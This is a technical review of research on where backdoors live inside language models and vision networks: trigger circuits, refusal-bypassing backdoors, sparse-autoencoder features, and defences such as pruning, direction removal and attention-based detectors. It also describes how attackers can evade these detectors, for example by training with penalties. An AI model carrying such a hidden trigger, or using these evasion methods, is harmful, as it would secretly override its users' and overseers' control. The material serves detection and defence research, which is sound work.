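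Kulumba and colleagues tried to measure the angle directly by averaging the differences between French and English sentences at each layer. These differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the signal, they found no stable French direction to which the signal could be orthogonal. They therefore treat their causal experiments as the main evidence.

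Even if the trigger direction were reliably orthogonal to the French direction, that would not show that the backdoor has a separate pathway. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so almost any signal unrelated to French would be nearly orthogonal to the French direction. The probes were also trained on only 30 sentence pairs per layer. Many different boundaries can separate so few examples in a space this large, and a different one might have detected the trigger.

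### What must pass through the final position

The circuit also has what Kulumba and colleagues call a serial bottleneck, meaning that corrupting the final position at any layer stops the switch. The architecture guarantees part of this result. The model predicts the next word from the final position alone, so once the last attention layer has run, no other position can affect the prediction, and corrupting the final position would stop any trigger from working.

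The result for early layers is more informative. When the researchers corrupted the final position at layer 5, most of the trigger's tokens were intact at other positions, and 26 later layers could have read them again but didn't rebuild the signal. However, the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so its last token was corrupted too. Later heads may have failed because the trigger was incomplete, not because they lacked a second route. Placing ordinary words between the trigger and the end of the prompt would distinguish these explanations.

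A backdoor that switches the output language may also not need to carry the trigger signal as far as other backdoors do. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make more French likely, so the trigger may need to control only the start of the output. A backdoor that inserts a flaw halfway through a long program would have to preserve the signal for much longer or detect the trigger again.

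### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics* examines Gaperon with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation $x$ from a few active features:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. The researchers ablate a feature by leaving its term out of the sum, and steer with a feature by adding its direction to the activations on clean prompts.

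They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. Including translation requests excludes features that merely respond to an upcoming change of language. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found almost perfect detectors in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control.

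In one residual-stream autoencoder, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one of these features to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time, but adding features from attention or MLP outputs did so at most 2% of the time. These attention and MLP features may be early traces of the trigger, or each may contribute too little to the residual stream to change the output on its own.

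For German, removing the selected features of another autoencoder in the same layer cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but no feature from the main trigger-enriched tests at that layer could make clean prompts continue in German. German was less than 1% of the training data, so the model may switch to it less easily than to French and need several features to do so.

Autoencoders trained without triggered text hint at where the backdoor joins the ordinary pathway. At layer 15, they learned features that could switch the model's output on clean prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the real triggers worked only 16% of the time for French and never for German. The reconstructions had apparently lost the trigger's signal, even though they preserved features that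 control language.

At layer 26, some autoencoders trained without triggers did preserve the switch. Removing selected features then cut French continuations from 75% to 39% and German ones from 92% to 39%. The layers may differ because the signal starts in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, then moves into ordinary language features in later layers. The comparison isn't controlled well enough to prove this, because the autoencoders had different settings and the ones at layer 15 may have reconstructed triggered prompts poorly.

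The selected French features in the final layer seem to result from the switch to French rather than cause it. Adding them to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them from triggered prompts didn't reduce the switch.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the same features detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers where the researchers could compare them. The researchers found no shared features in the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model may have learned a more general response to such phrases, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

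### Backdoors that bypass refusals

Language switching is harmless and easy to measure, but it may be unusually easy to connect to an existing pathway. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Other 2026 studies suggest some do, at least near the output.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han et al., 2026) examines backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the representations of harmful requests were much the same with and without the trigger. In the middle layers, the triggered ones moved towards those of harmless requests, and by layer 31 they were more similar to harmless requests than to untriggered harmful ones. The trigger seems to make the model treat the request as harmless, so it can answer as usual.

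Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because the model answers both triggered and harmless requests but refuses harmful requests without the trigger. The same problem affects *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), which reports that a trigger lowers the final layer's activation along the model's ordinary refusal direction. A backdoor with a separate pathway would probably lower this activation too if it stopped the model from refusing. Changes in the middle layers are better evidence that the trigger affects the model's ordinary process for deciding whether to answer.

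Li and colleagues then looked for the neurons involved. For each neuron, they compared its average activation on triggered harmful requests, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with $A_{\text{normal}}$, the midpoint of its averages on harmless and untriggered harmful requests. They selected neurons with two positive averages if

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta
\quad\text{and}\quad
\frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda$$

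where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are chosen cut-offs. In some parts of the MLP, they also selected neurons whose average changed sign by a large enough amount. They then multiplied the selected neurons' weights by a small factor to weaken them.

Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons cut the average attack success rate across five models from 65.2% to 2.9%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Weakening a small part of the network can therefore disable these backdoors with little general damage. Intervening on attention heads did not achieve this in the reproduction of Yu and colleagues' work.

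The selected neurons may also have functions outside the backdoor. Suppose a neuron normally signals that a request is harmless, averaging 4 on harmless requests and 0 on harmful ones, so its normal value is 2. If the trigger raises it to 4 on harmful requests, the rule selects it at the cut-offs used for Llama-2 ($\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$). Other neurons could make up for its loss on harmless requests, so good performance afterwards doesn't rule out that the backdoor uses neurons that also handle ordinary requests.

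The method searched for strings that made the model's outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones, without starting from the attacker's trigger. Most of these strings looked like gibberish, but they worked about as well as the real triggers. Similar searches can find strings that bypass refusals in models without a backdoor, so some of the selected neurons may belong to a general route around refusals.

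### Shared routes between different backdoors

If backdoors borrow existing pathways, those with different triggers should sometimes depend on the same parts of the model. Mahmoud and colleagues found five sparse features in Qwen3-8B that each ranked among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. They tested these features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one of the five cut success by 96% for a backdoor that gave false sentiment ratings, 79% for one that gave unsafe advice, and 44% for one that made the model refuse harmless requests.

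The same feature mattered less in a sentiment backdoor that the attacker planted by editing the weights directly, where suppressing the feature cut attack success by only 42%. The route may depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor as well as on the behaviour, although the two sentiment backdoors also had different triggers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also discouraged the model from using the five feature directions while training it on poisoned data. The jailbreak backdoor then succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 95% after ordinary training. Evidently, the backdoor did not form easily without those directions. But fine-tuning may use some of them whatever behaviour it teaches. The result would be stronger evidence about backdoors in particular if the model could still learn new harmless behaviours under the same restriction.

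Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether backdoors share pathways by removing one and measuring the effect on the others. They studied eight backdoors in six models. Two switched the language, two changed the text's sentiment, two changed its capitalization and two produced a fixed sentence. They removed a backdoor by training the model for 20 steps on text in which its trigger had no effect.

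In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German switch or either capitalization backdoor also removed the French switch. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not remove it, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the loss. The backdoors could share a detection mechanism, because every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words and the model may have learned to ignore such sequences in general.

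A general tendency to ignore triggers can't explain everything, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had similar triggers and remained almost fully effective when the researchers removed other types of backdoor. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor, however, did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors use a broader or more robust mechanism. A separate pathway for the sentence would also explain why these backdoors survived, but not why removing them weakened some of the others.

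To look inside the models, they measured how much each attention head and MLP changed during a removal, then compared these profiles:

$$D_{ij}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{\,\ell}-\bar d_j^{\,\ell}\big|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the average size of the change in component $\ell$ when the researchers remove backdoor $i$. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the distance between them was small. But the distance compares only the sizes of the changes, so it would be zero if two removals moved a head's output by the same amount in opposite directions. A small distance therefore shows that the removals affected the same components, but they may have changed different signals.

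### Evidence for a separate circuit

*SafeSeek* (2026), by contrast, describes backdoor circuits as specialized and orthogonal to the model's normal abilities. The circuits it found in Llama and Qwen models contained only 1.7% and 6.8% of the components, respectively. Each circuit reproduced the attack 100% of the time and was inactive on clean prompts.

A small backdoor circuit can still consist of components that the clean model also uses. The paper also reports the overlap between the backdoor circuit and the clean model's graph, which leaves out the same share of components as the circuit itself. If "overlap" has its usual meaning, nearly all of the backdoor circuit is also part of the clean graph. This would be evidence that the backdoor is compact, but not that it is separate from the components the clean model uses.

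The size of a circuit also depends on how the model is trained. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak and Szablewski (2026) planted backdoors in three models using LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights. In each model, they found a circuit that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. When they allowed only a few units in the additional weights to be active at a time, the circuit was up to ten times smaller than with ordinary LoRA.

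These circuits consist of units that didn't exist before fine-tuning, so in that sense the backdoor has components of its own. But those units write into the residual stream of an otherwise unchanged model, and the model's original layers still have to turn the units' signal into text.

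## How vision transformers differ from convolutional networks

Vision transformers classify the same images as convolutional networks but, like language models, have a residual stream and attention heads. Comparing the two families can therefore show which features of a backdoor depend on the architecture. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that defences which work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers.

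### Why there may be no backdoor neuron to find

Each channel of a convolutional network passes through its own ReLU, which makes the channel a natural unit to test or remove. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no comparable nonlinearity. Layers interact with the stream only by normalizing it, multiplying the result by matrices, and adding vectors back to the stream. The parts of the normalization that act on each coordinate separately can be merged into those matrices.

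The stream's axes are therefore arbitrary. Suppose someone picks a rotation $R$, changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream into $RW$, and changes every matrix $A$ that reads from it into $AR^{\top}$. The stream now holds $Rh$ instead of $h$, but every reader receives the same numbers as before:

$$(AR^{\top})(Rh)=Ah$$

The network gives the same outputs, yet a feature that used to have its own coordinate now spreads over several.

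For example, suppose a stream has two numbers. The first holds ordinary content $c$, and the trigger adds 4 to the second, so a triggered image gives $(c, 4)$. Zeroing the second coordinate removes only the backdoor. After a 45-degree rotation, the same image gives $(0.71c-2.83,\ 0.71c+2.83)$, and later layers read the trigger along the direction $(-0.71, 0.71)$.

| Change to the rotated stream | Trigger reading, triggered image | Trigger reading, clean image |
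|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Zero the second coordinate | $2-0.5c$ | $-0.5c$ |
| Remove the direction $(-0.71, 0.71)$ | 0 | 0 |

After the rotation, zeroing a coordinate leaves half of the trigger's signal and mixes ordinary content into it. A clean image with $c=-4$ gives a reading of 2, the same reading as a triggered image with $c=0$. Removing the direction works as well as zeroing the coordinate did before the rotation.

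A ReLU rules out this kind of rotation. It leaves $(0, 4)$ unchanged but turns the rotated version, $(-2.83, 2.83)$, into $(0, 2.83)$, so the rotated network would behave differently. ResNet-18's skip connections also create a running sum, but a ReLU follows each addition, so the channels can't be rotated this way either.

The residual stream of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, has 768 coordinates at each position. If the trigger's direction were spread evenly over them, zeroing one would weaken the trigger signal by about 0.1%. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore consider searching for backdoor neurons less principled in transformers than in convolutional networks.

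That objection applies to the residual stream but not to every part of a transformer. Each MLP neuron passes through its own non-linear function, and attention heads are separate units. Weakening selected neurons disabled several backdoors in language models, and removing captured heads greatly weakened patch attacks on vision transformers.

### Removing a single direction

Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether one direction controls the backdoor in ViT-B/16 networks, which have 12 layers and cut each image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks came from the public benchmark already trained, with the trigger in 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images.

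For each network, the researchers computed the backdoor direction at every layer, added it to clean images and subtracted it from triggered ones. They then chose the layer where the combined success of these two tests rose most from the previous layer, and steered there without tuning the strength. In a separate test, they removed the chosen direction from the weights of the embedding layer and every attention and MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream.

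The table covers the 33 networks in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. The steering columns give the share of clean images that moved to the target class.

| Dataset | Networks | Steering the [CLS] token | Steering all tokens | Attack success before and after removal from the weights | Clean accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.3% | 96.5% | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% |
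| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 62.1% | 87.5% | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 89.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 67.6% | 93.7% | 97.7% → 6.7% | 82.8% → 82.0% |

Steering all tokens adds a different vector at each position (197 positions at the usual image size), so it can succeed even if the positions don't share a direction. Removing a direction from the weights is a stricter test because it deletes the same 768-dimensional vector from the layers' output at every position.

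Nearly all of the remaining 6.7% comes from blended triggers on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training images triggered, the attack still succeeded 53.9% of the time after the removal. The dataset's average implies that the attack also succeeded more than half the time in at least one other blended network. The network may need several directions to represent a blended picture, because the picture looks different in each tile, but this doesn't fully explain the result, since the removal worked for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

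Clean accuracy is a weak check on this method, because it can hide the loss of a whole class. In CIFAR-100, each class makes up only 1% of the test images. The appendix also reports recall, apparently for the target class, which is the share of that class's clean images that the network recognizes. These are the figures for CIFAR-100 with 5% of the training images triggered, including two networks whose attacks were too weak for the main average:

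| Trigger | Attack success before and after removal | Target-class recall before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 78.7% → 0% | 91% → 70% |
| Patch (TrojanNN) | 99.7% → 0% | 90% → 0% |
| Blended image | 99.5% → 53.9% | 92% → 81% |
| Warping | 75.8% → 0% | 75% → 14% |
| Sample-specific noise | 98.0% → 0.1% | 89% → 74% |
| Colour quantization | 98.2% → 0% | 73% → 38% |

In the TrojanNN network, the removal evidently disabled the target class itself, so the attack would have failed even if the trigger detector had been untouched. The warping network also lost most of its ability to recognize the target class. Such losses are likely when the chosen direction comes from a late layer, where it largely represents a move towards the target class.

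Removing the direction was more selective on Tiny ImageNet. With TrojanNN triggers in 10% of the training images, it cut attack success from 99.8% to 0.8%, while recall fell only from 92% to 88%, so the direction in that network mostly represented the trigger. Overall, the evidence that one direction controls the backdoor is good, but the evidence that this direction does nothing else varies between networks.

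Like all uses of the backdoor direction, these experiments require the trigger.

### A test that reads only the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also designed a test that checks whether any early layers push directly towards one class. It needs neither the trigger nor any images.

The final layer computes the logit of class $i$ by multiplying the [CLS] token's last vector by a fixed vector $c_i$. Each column $w_j$ of an earlier output matrix is what one internal unit writes into the stream. The product $c_i\cdot w_j$ is therefore roughly what that unit would add to the class's logit if no later layer changed it. The test counts the large products in the first $n$ layers:

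$$s_i=\sum_{l=1}^{n}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\,|c_i\cdot w_j^{\,l}|>t\,\big]$$

The test flags the highest-scoring class if its lead over the runner-up is more than three times the standard deviation of the other classes' scores, or three times the threshold $t$ if the deviation is smaller than $t$. For example, if the top class scores 30, the runner-up scores 6 and the other scores have a standard deviation of 2, the lead is 24, which is 12 times the deviation.

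The test takes about a minute per network. It easily found backdoors with warping and colour-quantization triggers, and warping stood out at many combinations of $n$ and $t$. Results for sample-specific noise were borderline, and the test missed patch triggers entirely.

Ordinary recognition needs many layers to combine edges and textures into objects, so there is little benefit in an early layer pushing the output directly towards a class. A backdoor can work this way if a single tile is enough to detect the trigger. Warping and colour quantization alter nearly every tile, so an early layer can detect them without information from the rest of the image. A patch trigger occupies a particular place, and attention has to carry its signal from there to the [CLS] token.

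Early layers may still detect the patches that the test misses, because they could write the trigger's signal in another direction that later layers convert into evidence for the target class. The test also measures alignment without intervening. To check whether the attack depends on the shortcut, one could remove only the component of the early layers' output along $c_i$ for the target class, then measure attack success. An attacker who controls training could probably avoid the alignment altogether.

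### Heat maps that find the patch

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's prediction. For convolutional networks, the usual method is Grad-CAM, which weights the response maps of a late layer by their influence on the predicted class's score. For transformers, GradRollout multiplies the attention weights by the gradients of that score and combines the results across heads and layers.

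Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, compared such heat maps on ImageNet. They used the hidden-trigger attack, so the networks never saw the trigger during training. At test time, they pasted the trigger, a 30-by-30-pixel patch, onto each image, covered the hottest part of the heat map with a black square of the same size, and ran the network again. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the trigger and the black square, divided by the total area they cover.

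| Network | Overlap with the trigger | Attack success before covering | After covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 83.9% | 31.0% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% |

The first three networks are convolutional. Their maps highlighted regions that mattered on clean images, since covering those regions lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 13 points, compared with 2 points for ViT-Base. But the maps mostly missed the patch on triggered images. Two other mapping methods did no better on ResNet-18, so the failure isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

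Subramanya and colleagues attribute the contrast to the architecture, but their set-up limits what the experiment can show about backdoors. They trained only the final linear layer of each network, so no earlier layer could learn to detect the trigger. The maps therefore show how a clean network's features respond to an unfamiliar patch.

PatchConv also complicates the account because it is largely a convolutional network, with an attention layer replacing the usual averaging at the end. That layer alone may have made the patch visible, in which case the result depends more on attention-based maps than on how the network processes the image.

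Heat maps can locate triggers in convolutional networks that learned the trigger during training. *SentiNet* (2018) used Grad-CAM to isolate suspicious regions in a backdoored VGG-16 that recognized faces. It caught 99.2% of triggered images, with false alarms on at most 0.5% of clean ones. *Februus* (2019) cut out the hottest region and filled the gap with generated content. On traffic signs, this reduced attack success to zero for small stickers and to 1.9% for a sticker that covered a quarter of the image.

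Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a later paper, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, that heat maps work on convolutional networks when the trigger is a visible patch. However, *MISA* (2021) found that pixel-level maps matched a trigger poorly if it was large, central or spread out, and were no help when the trigger was a photo filter.

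The 2024 paper also tested attention more directly by replacing the self-attention layers of a small vision transformer with MLPs that mix information between tiles in fixed proportions. The average success rate of three attacks fell from 51% to 37%. The researchers suggest that self-attention lets a few tokens dominate the result and that fixed proportions prevent this. But the altered network was less accurate on clean images, at 73% instead of 78%, so part of the drop in attack success may come from generally weaker features.

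### Dropping and shuffling tiles

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) made a better-matched comparison. They fine-tuned two vision transformers and three convolutional networks, all pre-trained on the same large set of images, on the same triggered data.

Both families learned the backdoors. Patch attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time in the transformers and 89% to 97% in the convolutional networks, while warping succeeded at least 98% of the time in all of them. *You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, 2023) found that vision transformers seemed more vulnerable to patches than to blended images, but in these results they were no more vulnerable to patches than to warping.

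When Doan and colleagues removed random tiles from images, the transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs barely fell, even with almost half of the image gone, but patch attacks weakened once a small part was missing. In convolutional networks, clean accuracy fell much faster, and the attack still worked with more of the image missing.

The fall in attack success probably has more than one cause. If the trigger fits inside one tile of an 8 by 8 grid, removing a tenth of the tiles leaves it intact 90% of the time. A large fall after removing so few tiles means that the trigger spans several tiles or that the blank tiles interfere with its detection.

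Shuffling the tiles had the opposite effect on triggers that cover the whole image. The transformer's clean accuracy fell sharply, but the attack remained almost as effective. Shuffling breaks up the shapes of objects but leaves the part of the trigger inside each tile intact. The transformer can apparently detect the trigger even when the tiles are out of order, which fits the idea that early layers can recognize some triggers one tile at a time. The gap between clean accuracy and attack success was smaller in convolutional networks.

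Doan and colleagues used these differences to build a detector. It repeatedly drops or shuffles an image's tiles and counts how often the prediction changes. Unusually many changes after dropping tiles suggest a patch trigger, and unusually few after shuffling them suggest a whole-image trigger.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT: triggered images caught | ViT: false alarms | ResNet-18: triggered images caught | ResNet-18: false alarms |
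|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1% | 89% | 11% |
| Patch, traffic signs | 95% | 1% | 94% | 10% |
| Patch, Tiny ImageNet | 96% | 35% | 99% | 44% |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 17% | 49% | 11% |
| Reflection, traffic signs | 84% | 4% | 80% | 3% |
| Reflection, Tiny ImageNet | 91% | 12% | 12% | 4% |

For patch triggers, the detector caught similar shares of triggered images in both networks, but it raised fewer false alarms on the transformer because the transformer's predictions on clean images were steadier, not because the backdoor differed. For reflection triggers, the transformer's advantage was very large on Tiny ImageNet but almost absent on traffic signs.

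### Which triggers attention reveals

Attention maps are much less useful when the trigger has no particular location. Subramanya and colleagues (2024) repeated the covering test on ViT-Base with a warping trigger. Covering the hottest region of the map reduced attack success from 41.8% to 36.0%, only slightly lower than the 39.6% that resulted from covering a random region.

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention can still reveal a blended trigger, through differences between heads instead of a location. It computes two scores from how each head distributes the [CLS] token's attention over the tiles. One is the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads in a layer, which is high if they all attend to the same place. The other is the variance across heads of the entropy of that attention, calculated with natural logarithms. Entropy is low for a narrowly focused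 head and high for one that spreads its attention widely. Suppose each of four heads normally attends evenly to 20 tiles, giving an entropy of 3.0 and a variance of zero. If a trigger makes two heads attend evenly to 4 tiles and the other two to 100, the average entropy is still 3.0, but the variance rises to 2.6.

The detection method takes the highest value of each layer-based score across all layers. It flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on a small set of clean images.

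| Attack | Trigger | Caught by similarity alone | Caught by entropy variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch | 100% | 80% |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100% | 90% |
| TrojViT | Several patches | 90% | 44% |
| BadVision | Blended pattern | 0% | 96% |

Some of this success comes from the choice of attacks. BadViT optimizes its patch to attract attention, so attention converges on the patch by design. TrojViT changes only the classification head, so its patches would attract the same attention in a clean network. Captured attention therefore doesn't prove that anyone altered the attention layers.

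Huang and colleagues also trained backdoors with a penalty for producing these signals. The blended attack then escaped detection completely, but its success rate fell from 99% to 35%. The attack was weaker but still worked, so their conclusion that avoiding the signals destroys a backdoor is too strong.

The location of attention therefore reveals patches but not blended or warped images, while the uneven spread between heads also reveals at least some blended triggers. Huang and colleagues didn't test warping or colour quantization, so attention may not reveal those at all, but they are the triggers that the weights-only test finds most easily. The method also can't detect triggers that are natural features, and it needs a [CLS] token.

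### The two families compared

In the table, a matched comparison is one in which the same researchers used the same attacks on both families.

| Aspect | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of localization | Channels, each with its own ReLU | A direction across many coordinates, though heads and MLP neurons can also matter | No |
| Route to the output | Backdoor channels in one layer feed those in the next, in one illustrated network | The stream carries the signal; with warping and colour quantization, early layers write towards the target class | No |
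| Effect of pruning | Removing at most a tenth of each layer's channels cut average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10, without the trigger | Removing one direction cut it from 97.7% to 6.7% over three datasets, but required the trigger | No |
| Heat maps, trigger hidden during training | Mostly miss the patch | Usually find the patch | Yes, but with different mapping methods and only the final layer trained |
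| Heat maps or attention, other triggers | Find small visible patches; poor for large or spread-out triggers | Find patches; little help in locating warping; differences between heads reveal some blended triggers | No |
| Dropping tiles, patch trigger | Clean accuracy falls quickly; the attack lasts longer | Clean accuracy holds; the attack weakens quickly | Yes |
| Shuffling tiles, whole-image trigger | Smaller gap between clean accuracy and attack success | Clean accuracy falls; the attack survives | Yes |

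## At what depth a network recognizes the trigger

Studies that ask where a network recognizes the trigger give answers ranging from the first layer to the last. Networks and triggers differ, but so does the meaning of "recognizes", which can refer to any of four depths:

- Decoding: the first layer where a probe can tell triggered inputs from clean ones.
- Combination: the first layer that responds to the complete trigger but not to its parts.
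- Arrival: the first layer where the signal is present, in a usable form, at the position that decides the output.
- Prediction: the layer where the evidence for the attacker's output overtakes the evidence for the correct one.

Suppose a 12-layer text classifier has a two-word trigger that can appear anywhere in a review. Each probe in the table reads one position. Patching copies the [CLS] token's activation from a run with the trigger into a run without it. The last column shows how far the target class would lead if the final classifier were applied to the [CLS] token's activation at that depth.

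| After layer | Probe: trigger or none | Probe: both words or one | Effect restored by patching [CLS] | Lead of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 99% | 50% | 0% | −6 |
| 2 | 99% | 96% | 3% | −6 |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 52% | −5 |
| 7 | 99% | 99% | 96% | −2 |
| 11 | 99% | 99% | 100% | +4 |

Studies can correctly place trigger recognition at different depths, depending on how they measure it. A probing study would place it at the embeddings, and a study with incomplete triggers would place it at layer 2. A patching study would place it at layer 5 or 7, depending on whether it required half of the effect or nearly all of it. A study of the prediction would place it after layer 7.

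Real networks show similar gaps. Kulumba and colleagues found that in Gaperon-8B, the trigger's tokens carry all the necessary information from layer 0, the signal reaches the last position in layers 3 to 7, and the last layer converts it into French output.

A probe can decode the trigger from nearly the first layer because the trigger is in the input. A rare word has its own embedding, so a probe at that word's position can detect it before the network has processed it. Measuring where the network combines the parts of a trigger takes more care, since a probe may learn to detect only one part. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme about backdoor detection, describes how researchers guarded against this by putting the last word of the trigger into some of the inputs without an active trigger, so that a probe couldn't succeed by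 detecting that word alone.

In convolutional networks, filter size sets the minimum depth at which a single unit can combine all of a trigger's pixels. After $k$ layers of 3-by-3 filters without downsampling, a unit's receptive field is a square $2k+1$ pixels wide. A 2-by-2 trigger fits within the receptive field of a first-layer unit, while a 5-by-5 trigger needs at least two layers. These networks usually have no single position that decides the output, so moving information about the trigger to such a position isn't a separate step.

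### Where triggered images differ most from the target class

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, compared clean and triggered images at every layer of two convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNetV2 trained on traffic signs. They used six attacks. For each layer, they averaged the activations of some clean images of the target class, then measured the cosine similarity between this average and the activations of clean and triggered images.

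In the second half of the network, clean images of the target class moved towards the centre first and triggered images followed later. The gap between them was therefore widest at an intermediate layer, which the researchers call the critical layer.

One detector finds the layer where clean images move towards the centre most sharply. It adds up an image's similarities to the centre at that layer and the two before it, and flags the image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images. It caught 98% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of them on traffic signs, with false alarms on 1.3% and 5.9% of clean images respectively.

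They also tested the ResNet-18's layers one at a time for two of the attacks, counting each residual block as one layer, for a total of ten layers.

| Layer | Warping: triggered images caught | New trigger for each image: triggered images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 0% | 61% |
| 6 | 0% | 79% |
| 7 | 69% | 89% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 60% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 2% |

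False alarms stayed below 2.5% at every layer. Detection worked best at layer 8 for both attacks, but the signal built up gradually for one and appeared suddenly for the other. Both groups looked alike at layer 10, which produces the logits, because the network gives them the same label.

Defenses usually examine the last layer before the classifier, which can therefore be too late. For a patch trigger on traffic signs, activation clustering found 0.3% of triggered images at that layer and 96% at the layer selected by Jebreel and colleagues' method. Their own detector likewise improved from 1.3% to 99.99%. But no single rule always finds the best layer. With warping on traffic signs, the widest gap between clean and triggered images fell outside the three layers that their method uses, although those layers still separated the images well enough for detection. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses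 in Computer Vision Domain* recommends combining evidence from several layers because warping and frequency-based triggers leave signals at different depths.

The critical layer comes just before the triggered images move towards the target class, so it is a measure of prediction, not of where the network detects the trigger. At layer 8, a triggered dog may be far from the centre of the "frog" class because it still looks like a dog. Jebreel and colleagues explain this distance by saying that the trigger has not yet taken effect. A network that detected the 2-by-2 patch in layer 1 and kept the signal in a single channel until layer 9 could produce the same curve. Comparing triggered dogs with clean dogs at each layer would reveal such an early signal.

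Training can also reduce the gap by penalizing triggered images that point away from the target class's centre. With a penalty weight of 0.9, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 97% of the time, and the detector still caught 94% of triggered images. At 0.91, the detector caught only 24%, but clean accuracy had dropped from 90% to 80%.

### Swapping layers between a clean and a backdoored network

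Another way to locate a backdoor is to exchange layers. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, trained a network on clean data and then trained a copy of it further on triggered data. With $A$ as the attack success rate, they scored each layer $l$ of the backdoored copy by

$$\Delta A(l)=A_{\text{backdoored}}-A_{\text{backdoored, with clean layer } l}$$

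A large drop means the attack depends on the changes training made to that layer. To find which changes are enough, they copied layers in the opposite direction, from the backdoored network into the clean one. They started with the highest-scoring layer and stopped when the attack worked 95% as well as in the backdoored network. They call the copied layers "backdoor-critical". *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same two-way test.

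In a small network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, only the weights of the first fully connected layer were critical. Replacing them with weights from a clean network stopped the attack, and copying them into the clean network was enough to make the attack work there. Copying all the other weights instead did not make it work. Moving the trigger to another part of the image didn't change the result.

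The share of critical layers in ResNet-18 depended heavily on the trigger:

| Trigger | Critical layers | Is the final layer critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 9% | Yes, for all three shapes tested |
| Varying triggers made by a neural network | 41% | Not stated |
| Photo filter | 7% (three convolutional layers) | No |

Critical layers tended to be deep and mostly stayed the same across different initial weights. At the lowest learning rate, their number rose from 7 to 10 as training went from 20 to 50 epochs, while at higher rates it stayed between 4 and 6. In BERT classifiers, the critical weights included the attention matrices of layers near the output, though the final layer was not critical. This fits the late position of the attention heads captured by triggers.

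Layer swapping can miss early detection because it measures only where training changed something the backdoor needs. Suppose the trigger is a white square, and a channel in the first layer outputs 5 whenever the square is present, in both the clean and the backdoored network. In the clean network, this channel has no influence on the target class, but training on triggered images gives it a large weight in a later layer. Replacing that later layer with the clean network's version would stop the attack, but replacing the first layer would have no effect, even though the first layer detects the trigger.

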